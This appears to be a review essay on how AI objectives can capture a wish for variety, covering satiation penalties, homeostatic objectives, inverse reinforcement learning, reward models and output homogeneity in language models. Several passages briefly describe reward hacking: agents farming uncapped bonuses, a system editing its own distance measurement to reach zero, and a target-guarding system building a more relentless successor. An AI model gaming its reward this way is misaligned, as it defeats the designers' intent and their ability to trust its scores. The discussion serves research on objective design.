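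A strong penalty can also prevent the system from finishing anything. If a job takes three sittings in a row, the stock before each sitting is 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the total penalty is 1.25 times the weight. At a weight of 4 the penalty is 5 points, and the reward for a worthwhile job can easily exceed that. At a weight of 40 it is 50 points, and the system will abandon most jobs or never start them.

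One of Metoyer's experiments suggests the same thing. Agents with only a need for new views solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew four times as fast. Agents given a small bonus for views they had seldom seen solved it in 17 of 20. But Metoyer also multiplied the faster-growing need by a coefficient six times as large, so the result doesn't show whether the need's growth rate or its size caused the failures.

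Designers can find such problems by planning the same month with many different weights on the variety term and reading the resulting menus. The total score alone would not reveal them, because the planner reports the best score available at each weight, even if the menu with that score includes no dinners.

### Bounded objectives as a safeguard

Pihlakas and Pyykkö argue for building limits into objectives from the start. Living things keep quantities such as food and water within a healthy range, a process called homeostasis, because too little or too much is harmful. A homeostatic objective similarly penalises distance from a target in either direction, so the system has no reason to keep increasing a quantity. Pihlakas and Pyykkö argue that this lowers the stakes of optimisation and weakens the incentive for extreme actions. They also want systems to balance several objectives, because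 a surplus of one thing, such as food, can't make up for a lack of another, such as water.

This suits many wishes for variety. A family may want lasagne about once a week and be disappointed to have it every night or never. McAlister's ideal stocks of sweetness and caffeine work this way.

There is also a mathematical argument for rewarding the relief of needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers paths that end at the target, with each later reward worth a fraction δ of the one before. If d₀ is the starting distance from the target, the total reward for getting closer works out as

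d₀ − (1 − δ) × (the discounted total of later distances).

The path with the highest reward is therefore the one that stays closest to the target overall. But "closest" here refers to the distance the system measures, so a system that can edit the measurement can make the distance zero without meeting anybody's need.

Metoyer's experiments give some support for capping the reward. In a version of the training that left out a common rescaling step, there was no farming in any of the runs with a capped reward. An uncapped bonus for each event led to farming in all 20 runs, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. A cap would similarly limit the reward a system could get from watching a noisy TV. But the system could reach the cap by watching the TV alone, leaving no reward for real variety.

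Limits don't prevent repetition when the same item is listed more than once. If a menu lists the same lasagne four times, a target of one a week for each listing produces four lasagnes a week. A learning system may also still fail at a task after a limit removes its incentive to abandon it, as the runs with a free reset showed.

A bounded target also doesn't limit how much effort a system puts into hitting it. A system that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin might keep guarding and recounting them for tiny gains in certainty, or build a more relentless system to do so. Supporters of homeostatic objectives reply that the system should have many objectives, so that excessive guarding comes at the expense of the others. This works only if the designer has listed the objectives that the guarding would harm.

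Learning systems can have trouble with bounded objectives even when there is no loophole to exploit. In Pihlakas and Pyykkö's grid world, the agent had to eat neither too little nor too much. Simple hand-written rules scored 8.2 on average, while random behaviour scored about −91. Agents trained for a million steps by three standard methods scored between −91 and −92 when the layout kept changing, so they had learned nothing useful about how much to eat. The best of them reached −73 when the layout stayed the same.

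In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, similar problems as text, without a map. Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target for 100 steps. With two independent quantities, they sometimes let one grow far past its limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended with one quantity 3 above its target of 100 and the other 10,978 above. Near the end, it was taking more than 300 units at a time for one point each, while the penalty for excess was over 100,000 points per step.

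Both models are much weaker than current ones, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected failures without reporting how common they were. The reward penalised the excess heavily and the models could see every penalty, so the reward didn't cause the failures. One suggested explanation is that the models copied their own recent actions. In a harvesting task, GPT-4o mini started taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, and was still doing so at the end, when the supply had reached its maximum and the model could have taken more.

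A system may therefore repeat itself out of something like habit, even when its objective penalises repetition. Short tests can miss this. In another run with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps before one began to climb. If an assistant failed after the same number of dinners, a designer who simulated only a month of them would miss the failure.

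## Inferring the preference from behaviour

People who have never said they want variety still act on that wish when they cook, shop or choose a song. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from such behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it together with a closely related method that economists developed independently.

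### Working backwards from choices

The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. The usual one is that people make some mistakes, but that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / (the sum of e^(βQ(b)) over every available action b).

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after action a, including later rewards, and β describes how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always take the best action. If β is 1 and the family thinks only about tonight, it will choose a lasagne worth 9 over a curry worth 8 on 73% of evenings. If the lasagne were worth 3 points more than the curry instead of 1, the family would choose it on 95% of evenings.

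In one standard version, the designer lists the features the reward might depend on and gives each a trial weight. The program works out how somebody with those weights would behave, and compares how often each feature would appear with how often it appears in the log. It raises the weights of features it predicted too rarely, lowers those of features it predicted too often, and repeats until the counts match. Rawat and Rust explain that the resulting weights also make the observed choices as probable as possible.

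Suppose the family alternates lasagne and curry for 30 nights. If the only features are the numbers of lasagnes and curries, the program gives both dishes the same score and stops, because tossing a coin each night would also produce about 15 of each. Equal scores imply that the family doesn't care what it eats. But a coin would produce about 14.5 repeats in the 29 pairs of successive nights, and the log contains none. If the designer adds repeats as a feature, the program gives them a negative weight. Without a limit, it would keep lowering that weight forever, because a larger penalty always fits a log with no repeats better.

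Somebody therefore still has to think of repetition as a possible feature before the program can infer that people dislike it. With suitable features and enough data, the method can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a version for Google Maps with 360 million parameters. It learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A household provides far less data about its preferences for meals, since it has only 365 dinners a year.

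*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same formula to many other kinds of behaviour, including corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. It treats each as a choice that is approximately rational given what the person wants. The system needs the choice set, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding function, which translates each option into a course of action whose reward the system can calculate.

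Suppose somebody cancels the assistant's third lasagne in a row. The choice set contains cancelling and doing nothing. Cancelling translates into an evening when the assistant stops work, and doing nothing translates into lasagne. The system then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward).

If a family chooses to have no planned dinner rather than a third lasagne, reward functions that rate the lasagne higher become less probable. Jeon and colleagues warn that the system may be wrong about which options were available when nobody has stated them. For example, if the fridge contained only lasagne, eating it is not evidence that the family prefers it to curry.

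### What the state of a kitchen reveals

People's surroundings also contain evidence of their choices. Shah and colleagues gave a robot the task of reaching a purple door, with no instructions about the vase in its way. They developed an algorithm that learns from a single look at the room. For each candidate reward, it calculates the probability of the room's present state by adding up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have acted before the robot arrived that lead to that state. It then finds the reward that makes the present state most probable and adds a multiple of the reward Alice specified.

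If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have walked through this one at some point, so the intact vase is evidence that she cares about it. The carpet would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it, so its condition is almost no evidence of her preference. The algorithm gave carpets a small positive weight when it was given Alice's starting point, because most of her possible routes crossed one. This weight nearly disappeared when the algorithm considered every possible starting point.

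Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives: following the specified reward alone, penalising any change to the room, and penalising actions that put some states out of reach. Only their algorithm learned to pick apples after seeing two in a basket. It was also the only one to keep a toy train supplied with batteries when the specified reward didn't mention the train. But it broke a vase that was nowhere near Alice's route, because the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm avoided this vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes passed the vase.

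A wish for variety could leave similar traces. If the family liked lasagne best and didn't mind repetition, its cupboard would probably contain a lot of pasta sheets and little else. A cupboard with ingredients for ten dishes suggests the family wants other dishes too. The inference fails if the shop's supplies or visitors' gifts explain the mixture. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit using oxygen, which people want in the air although they didn't put it there.

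The algorithm can also confuse means with ends. In the toy train example, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because either preference would have left nearly the same evidence. Similarly, an empty jar of curry paste could mean that the family enjoys curry or that it wanted to clear the shelf.

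A snapshot contains little information about order or timing. Fifteen empty lasagne trays and fifteen empty curry jars could come from a month of alternating dinners or from two weeks of one dish followed by two weeks of the other. The inference also depends on how long the person is assumed to have been active. When the assumed time was much too long, the algorithm inferred that Alice cared little about apples, since she could have picked many more, but it was still good at inferring what the robot should avoid. When the assumed time was too short, it learned less about her preferences in general.

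Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. They assume that the robot knows exactly how its actions affect the room, that a person has written the list of features, and that the worlds are small enough for a program to consider every state. Their reward also doesn't depend on what happened earlier, so it can't represent a dislike of repetition.

### Inferring a reward that depends on the past

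A dated kitchen log provides much stronger evidence. Suppose lasagne and curry alternate for ten nights, starting with lasagne. One explanation is fixed taste, where the family likes both dishes equally and past dinners don't matter. Another is satiation, where lasagne is again worth 9 and curry 8, but a repeat loses 4 points.

If β is 1 and the family chooses one evening at a time, this exact sequence has a probability of about 0.001 under the fixed-taste explanation and about 0.56 under the satiation explanation, a likelihood ratio of about 570 to 1 in favour of satiation. Most of this evidence comes from the order of the dishes, since the ratio drops to about 3.4 to 1 if the log records only that the family ate each dish five times.

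*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for inferring reward machines from behaviour alone. A reward machine has a limited memory of past events. Each entry in the data contains the expert's situation and action, along with the sequence of relevant events up to that point. For every candidate machine, the program replays the events to find which memory state the machine would have been in, then calculates how probable the expert's action was under that machine.

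The program starts with a random machine and repeatedly proposes changes to the machine's rules and rewards. It accepts improvements, and sometimes a worse machine so that it doesn't get stuck. Over time it accepts worse machines less often and makes smaller changes. It also favours simple machines, in which most events earn no reward and leave the memory unchanged.

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grid worlds. In the coffee delivery task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the expert averaged a reward of 0.55, while an agent trained on the inferred reward machine averaged 0.68. In a version with weak and strong coffee, the expert averaged 1.37 and the agent 2.0. The agent could do better because the researchers had made the expert's behaviour noisy. In the third task, reaching a charging station, the two did equally well.

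The program needed between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations per task. It also had to be given the machine's number of memory states and the possible reward values. For n memory states, m kinds of event and G reward values, there are (nG)^(nm) possible machines. A machine that records last night's dinner, with two dishes and four reward values, has n = 3, m = 2 and G = 4, which gives about 3 million candidates. With 20 dishes and the same four values, n = 21 and m = 20, which gives about 10⁸⁰⁸.

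A satiation formula is much easier to fit because the program has to find only 22 numbers: 20 base values, one decay rate and one penalty weight. But it can't find them all from a regular pattern. If the family always alternates two dishes, a decay rate of 0.5 with a weight of 4 takes about 1.3 points off every dinner, and so does a rate of 0.2 with a weight of 32. If the family then ate the same dish two nights running, the penalty for the second dinner would be about 2.7 points in the first case and 6.7 in the second. The program could distinguish the two cases only if the log included some irregular gaps, such as a holiday or a night of leftovers.

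### What consumption logs show

Online services have far more data on repeated choices than any kitchen does. *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) used data on YouTube videos, Wikipedia pages, restaurant listings and places people had visited to study which earlier choice a person would return to. According to *RepeatNet* (2018), its main finding was that the best predictor is how recently the person last chose something.

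This result is compatible with a dislike of repetition, because people can play a new song several times this week and be tired of it next month. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) describes the relation between exposure and liking as an inverted U, in which liking rises over the first few exposures and then falls. *Ex2Vec* (2023) applies this pattern to music recommendation.

A play count can't show whether a listener's liking for a song is still rising or has started to fall. According to *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), recommender systems have commonly treated more plays as stronger evidence that someone likes an item, without testing this assumption or allowing for satiation. Such a system would assign its highest confidence to a song when the listener has played it so often that they are getting tired of it.

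The gaps between a person's plays of a song tend to grow before the person abandons it. This timing seems to offer better evidence of boredom, but *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* reproduces the pattern with a model that contains no boredom. It suggests that the gaps may grow simply because researchers are looking at items that people eventually stopped choosing.

Growing gaps between plays of a song are weak evidence of satiation by themselves. Suppose a listener always picks a song by copying a random one of their last ten plays. A song that appears three times among those ten has a 30% chance of coming up next. If it happens to drop to one appearance, the chance falls to 10%, and the song may soon vanish from the list. Its last few gaps will tend to be long even though the listener never tired of it. Ratings, skipped songs or a later return to the song would help distinguish satiation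 from chance.

Logs might also show when people have had enough novelty. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point at which more varied recommendations stop helping a user. They used about 1 million MovieLens ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, and about 19 million plays by 1,000 people on the music service Last.fm. They ran four standard recommenders and measured how evenly each list was spread over kinds of content. One of their main measures of usefulness was whether the list contained the item the person chose next.

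For the Last.fm data, this hit rate fell steadily under one recommender as lists became more varied, while under another it rose at first and then levelled off. The curves for films were flatter. Ayiku and colleagues also found that people with short histories reached their limit earlier, and recommend adjusting the amount of novelty for each user.

That advice is plausible, but this experiment gives it only limited support. The study used old logs, so the people in it never saw the lists. A varied list may miss someone's next choice because its recommendations are more spread out, even if the person would have enjoyed them. The hit rate also rises when a recommender correctly predicts the same song again, even if the listener would have welcomed a change.

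The result for short histories could be partly an effect of the method. Ayiku and colleagues sorted recommendations into levels of variety and placed each user's limit at the first level where usefulness did not rise. If a user's scores were pure noise, this rule would put the limit at the first comparison half the time, and by the second comparison five times in six. Scores from short histories are noisier because they are based on fewer choices, so the rule will tend to give those users earlier limits even if they tolerate as much novelty as everyone else.

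### Different rewards with the same behaviour

Even if the log is complete and the family chooses according to the exponential formula, the log doesn't determine the reward. With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards to find. The choices give only S × (A − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the resulting ambiguity as a theorem. Choose any number h(s) for each state s, and let δ be the weight of the next period's reward relative to this one's. Behaviour stays the same if the reward r changes to

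r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. (If chance affects the next state, h(s′) stands for its average.) *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that every reward with the same behaviour has this form.

In the family's case, let the state be last night's dinner and let δ be 1 for simplicity. Setting h to 2 for lasagne and 0 for curry turns reward A into reward B:

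| Last night, then tonight | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Curry, then lasagne | 9 | 11 |
| Lasagne, then curry | 8 | 6 |
| Lasagne, then lasagne | 5 | 5 |
| Curry, then curry | 4 | 4 |

Reward A subtracts 4 points for repeating either lasagne or curry, while reward B subtracts 6 for repeating lasagne and 2 for repeating curry. Both give the same total for any run of dinners that starts and ends with the same dish, so we can't tell from the family's choices which reward is right.

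The family's choices do determine the sum of the two penalties, which is 8 in both cases. The value of h for each dish cancels out of this sum, whatever δ is. The designer can calculate the sum from the log as 1/β times the difference between the log-odds of choosing lasagne after curry and the log-odds of choosing lasagne after lasagne. If the family chooses lasagne on 90% of nights after curry and 10% of nights after lasagne, the sum is about 4.4/β. The designer can therefore infer a wish for variety despite this ambiguity, as long as the family plans in the way the formula assumes.

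The calculation depends on people making some mistakes. If the family never repeated a dish, the log-odds would be infinite, and we could infer from the log only that the penalty was large enough to prevent repeats. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) proves a similar result for players who receive recommendations. Noisy responses make it possible to infer how strong the players' preferences are, up to some ambiguity, but learning becomes impossible as the players approach perfect rationality.

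Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. This let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones. For dinners, the designer might assume that cooking nothing is always worth zero. If that is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even if they reproduce the family's choices perfectly.

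Observing people in different circumstances can also help. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the person plans.

Even a perfectly competent agent's behaviour in new circumstances is uncertain to an observer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work in its present patients. An observer cannot tell which treatment it would choose for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed, because its behaviour so far fits two sets of beliefs about how the disease works, and these lead to opposite choices. They derive conditions under which an observer can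 at least rule out some actions.

### Separating what people want from how well they plan

All these results assume a known connection between what people want and how they act. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, habits and mistakes. An explanation of a policy π is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

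Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Further observation can't help identify the reward, because the observer is already assumed to know all of π, which covers what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann list three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour. Applied to the family, they are:

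- The family wants nothing at all, and its planner simply produces the dinners it eats.
- The family gets a point for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The family loses a point for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An assistant that accepted the first explanation could serve anything. If it accepted the second, it would copy the family's dinners, including the burnt ones, and if it accepted the third, it would serve whatever the family never chooses. Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

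Scientists usually reject strange explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short extra instruction turns any explanation into the policy it explains, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The three extreme explanations add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

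A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For instance, it would have to specify that the family orders too much variety when it plans a month ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this rather than prove it, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". They cite evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and can change when someone hears a new argument.

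The remaining argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward in a sensible explanation and have the planner minimise the reward instead of maximising it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. So we can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether the family dislikes repetition and mostly avoids it, or loves repetition and is very bad at getting it.

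One could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but the designer would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

### A year of porridge

Suppose someone could have porridge or eggs each morning and eats porridge on 98% of days. At least four explanations fit:

- **Liking:** Porridge is worth 9 to them and eggs are worth 5.
- **Effort:** Porridge is worth 6, less 3 because they are tired of it. Eggs are worth 7, less 8 for the trouble of cooking them before work.
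- **Habit:** They have what they had yesterday on nearly every morning, without comparing the options.
- **Poverty:** They can hardly ever afford eggs.

Porridge leads by 4 points under both the liking and effort explanations, so with β = 1 it makes up 98.2% of breakfasts under either. A longer log would not show which is right. The difference matters once an assistant offers to cook. Porridge still leads by 4 points if the person likes it, but if effort was the obstacle, eggs are now worth 7 and porridge 3. An assistant that learned from the log alone might keep serving porridge to someone who had been tired of it for years and had eaten it only to save effort.

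Paying for the eggs would similarly test whether the person eats porridge because they can't afford eggs. Liking and habit are harder to separate, since both predict that the person will keep eating porridge. Even if the habit weakens after a fortnight away, somebody still has to decide whether the habit was a mistake or part of what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to this decision.

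### Ways to make the inference possible

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must be relying on more than the behaviour they see. Researchers have tried to give AI systems similar additional information by modelling known biases, making explicit assumptions about values, and combining different kinds of evidence.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. The model divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

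In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model takes into account that the person went to the café by a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop, and gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is too close to an even split to be strong evidence that the model infers preferences the way people do.

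A bias model can only infer explanations that its designer has included. In another experiment, Evans and colleagues asked people to rate reasons why someone who usually went to the café had ended up at the doughnut shop. One option was that the person wanted variety, though people gave higher ratings to temptation. The model had no term for variety, so it could only attribute the choices of someone who simply liked a change to temptation, a mistake or randomness. A designer can add satiation to such a model, but then has to decide how much of the person's behaviour to attribute to each cause.

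Any model of this kind will also be somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Researchers can use such conditions to check whether a certain habit would mislead a method, but not to determine whether someone who keeps eating porridge has that habit or just likes porridge.

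Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. For example, the designer could assume that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random. Few people would object to that assumption, and it would rule out the family that always does what it likes least. It would not settle the porridge case, because a habit can also work fairly well. That case requires a more debatable assumption, such as that a habit counts as a preference only if the person would endorse it on reflection.

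The remaining approach is to collect different kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues' formula lets a system combine them by multiplying their probabilities, if it treats them as independent given the reward. Suppose that after a year of porridge breakfasts, the assistant still thinks liking and effort are equally likely explanations, and it offers to cook either porridge or eggs. The person would choose eggs with a probability of 1.8% under the liking explanation and 98.2% under the effort explanation. If they choose eggs, that one choice shifts the odds from even to about 55 to 1 in favour of effort.

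The person may have responded to one offer out of politeness or curiosity, so the assistant should repeat the offer on other mornings. If they keep choosing porridge, the assistant could ask whether they are tired of it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to their answer, because answering is behaviour and a planner could make someone say the opposite of what they want. The designer has to assume that people mostly answer honestly and know whether they are tired of porridge. That is easier to accept than the assumption that every bowl was the best available choice, although someone who has eaten the same thing for ten years may not know whether they would like a change.

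## Learning the preference from comparisons and ratings

A system that only observes what people choose has to infer their reasons. Asking them to compare results gives more direct evidence, and developers of language models do this on a large scale in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

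The method suits preferences that nobody can write as a formula, because raters only have to recognise a better answer. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter on this kind of training, describes the reward model as a proxy objective. Like any proxy, it can leave out things that people care about. For example, raters who see an answer by itself can't tell whether a user would already have seen nine like it.

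### From choices to scores

Reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is an answer's score, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the exponential choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and β set to 1. A neural network calculates r from the request and the answer. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The network can then score answers that no rater has read.

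Suppose a user asks for a metaphor about time. "Time is a river" scores 2.0 and "time is a weaver" scores 1.5, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the river 62% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101.5 would fit the raters' choices equally well.

Different groups of raters could produce that 62%. Each rater might slightly prefer the river, or 62% of them might always choose it and the rest never. They might also choose it 80% of the time in the first half of a shift and 44% in the second half, after reading dozens of rivers. The choices would then contain evidence of satiation, but a program that ignores their order would miss it. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that preferences can shift while somebody labels many examples in a row, although the usual method treats the examples as independent.

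The usual justification for a single score is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It applies only to preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* concludes that essentially none of them hold for raters, whose preferences drift and depend on context. Someone who has just eaten lasagne may choose curry today and lasagne tomorrow. These choices are sensible, but they appear inconsistent if a program records only the two dishes.

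Disagreement between raters is also a problem for reward models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 independent judgements on each item in a set of open-ended answers. Reward models matched people's ratings less well when the raters disagreed, even though the answers were of similar overall quality.

### Training against the score

The developer wants high scores, but also wants to keep the language model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective is therefore

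average score − τ × (distance from the original model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed, and τ is the weight of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* derives the best policy under this kind of objective, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes as

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score/τ).

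If the original model gives the river and the weaver equally often and τ is 0.1, training makes the river e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, times as likely as the weaver. The trained model therefore gives the river 99.3% of the time, although only 62% of the raters preferred it. With τ at 1, it would give the river 62% of the time, matching the raters.

In a common training method, the model writes several answers to one request, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If half the answers are rivers, which score 2, and half are weavers, which score 1.5, the average is 1.75. The weavers fall below it, so they become rarer even though the raters liked them nearly as much. This continues until the drift penalty balances the pressure towards rivers.

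The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also shows that the penalty prevents complete collapse, since every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. But the weaver keeps only 0.7%, so someone who wants a change will rarely get it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising the average score, and that the penalty only opposes it.

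The penalty can also preserve sameness already present in the original model. If two answers get the same score, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a strong bias towards rivers in the original model will remain.

### What single scores leave out

Suppose one person wants ten metaphors, and each repeat of a metaphor is worth half as much to them as the previous use. Ten river metaphors are worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, for a total of 4.00. Five river metaphors and five weaver metaphors are worth 6.78, the highest total for any mix of the two.

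| Ten answers | Sum of separate scores | Value when repeats lose half |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rivers | 20.0 | 4.00 |
| Five rivers, five weavers | 17.5 | 6.78 |

Training on separate scores makes the model's answers, taken together, worse for this person. Before training, ten independent answers from the even-handed model would be worth 6.61 to this person on average. After training, they would be worth 4.09, and about 93.5% of such sets would contain only rivers. But the average score of a single answer rises from 1.75 to almost 2.00, so the model improves by the developer's own measure.

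Changing the separate scores would only change which metaphor the model repeats, as with the fixed scores for dishes. Exactly equal scores would keep the original odds, but at this τ a gap of only 0.1 turns even odds into 73% against 27%. The model can be made to favour the mixed set only by scoring the set as a whole.

A person who asks the same question ten times will notice if every answer uses the river metaphor, but ten strangers who each ask once will not. The strangers won't be bored, though the raters who preferred the weaver metaphor lose something, and perhaps so does a culture in which everyone reads the same metaphor. A model that can read its earlier answers could avoid repeating them, as long as its training encouraged this.

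### How much current models repeat themselves

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group used variations on weaving. The researchers then sampled answers to 100 open-ended requests taken from real use, and measured their similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A value near 1 means that two texts have nearly the same meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

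*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these results. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a style even when their ideas differ, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks next to the 0.1 or so that unrelated answers get. Pairs with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, passed 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of the Hivemind tests. Models do converge, but less than the original comparison suggests.

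Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that the Hivemind researchers had collected from 43 other models. Weaving appeared in only 13.6% of the first set and 3.3% of the second, so it was one of many minor alternatives to the river. Answers about time were among the least varied of those for the twelve topics they tried.

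Nobody knows how often people would choose the river as a metaphor for time, though it has been a popular one since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but didn't use the answers because they suspected AI had written most of them.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids the problem of measuring similarity by asking for single words and counting exact matches. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the request was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

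Parikh could compare the models with people for 20 categories, using American students' answers from about 2004. The most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named an oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models hardly ever did.

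The comparison isn't exact. The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one on each list. A more diverse group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. Answering "oak" once is fine, so the finding matters more to a writer who asks for a tree for every new story.

Models that avoid the favourite often agree on the second choice as well. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Someone who consults three different assistants for variety may therefore get less of it than they expect.

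### Which stage of training causes it

The formula for training against a score combines the model's original odds of giving each answer with the answers' scores, and either can make the model's answers alike. Developers first train a base model to predict a large amount of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example answers. Next they train it on preferences, often through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't need a separate reward model. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

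Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
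|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

The two versions used the same methods but different data. The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by two AI models, while the Instruct version drew on more sources. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned model, so its broader examples restored some of the lost variety. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the variety, which is evidence against reinforcement learning in general being the cause of the loss.

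Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it came from wrong answers, which differ from one another. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, about 83% of the loss remained on a test of following exact instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of coding problems. Wrong answers can't explain the loss of variety in stories. An AI judge preferred individual stories from both final versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time, yet the stories had become 63% less varied.

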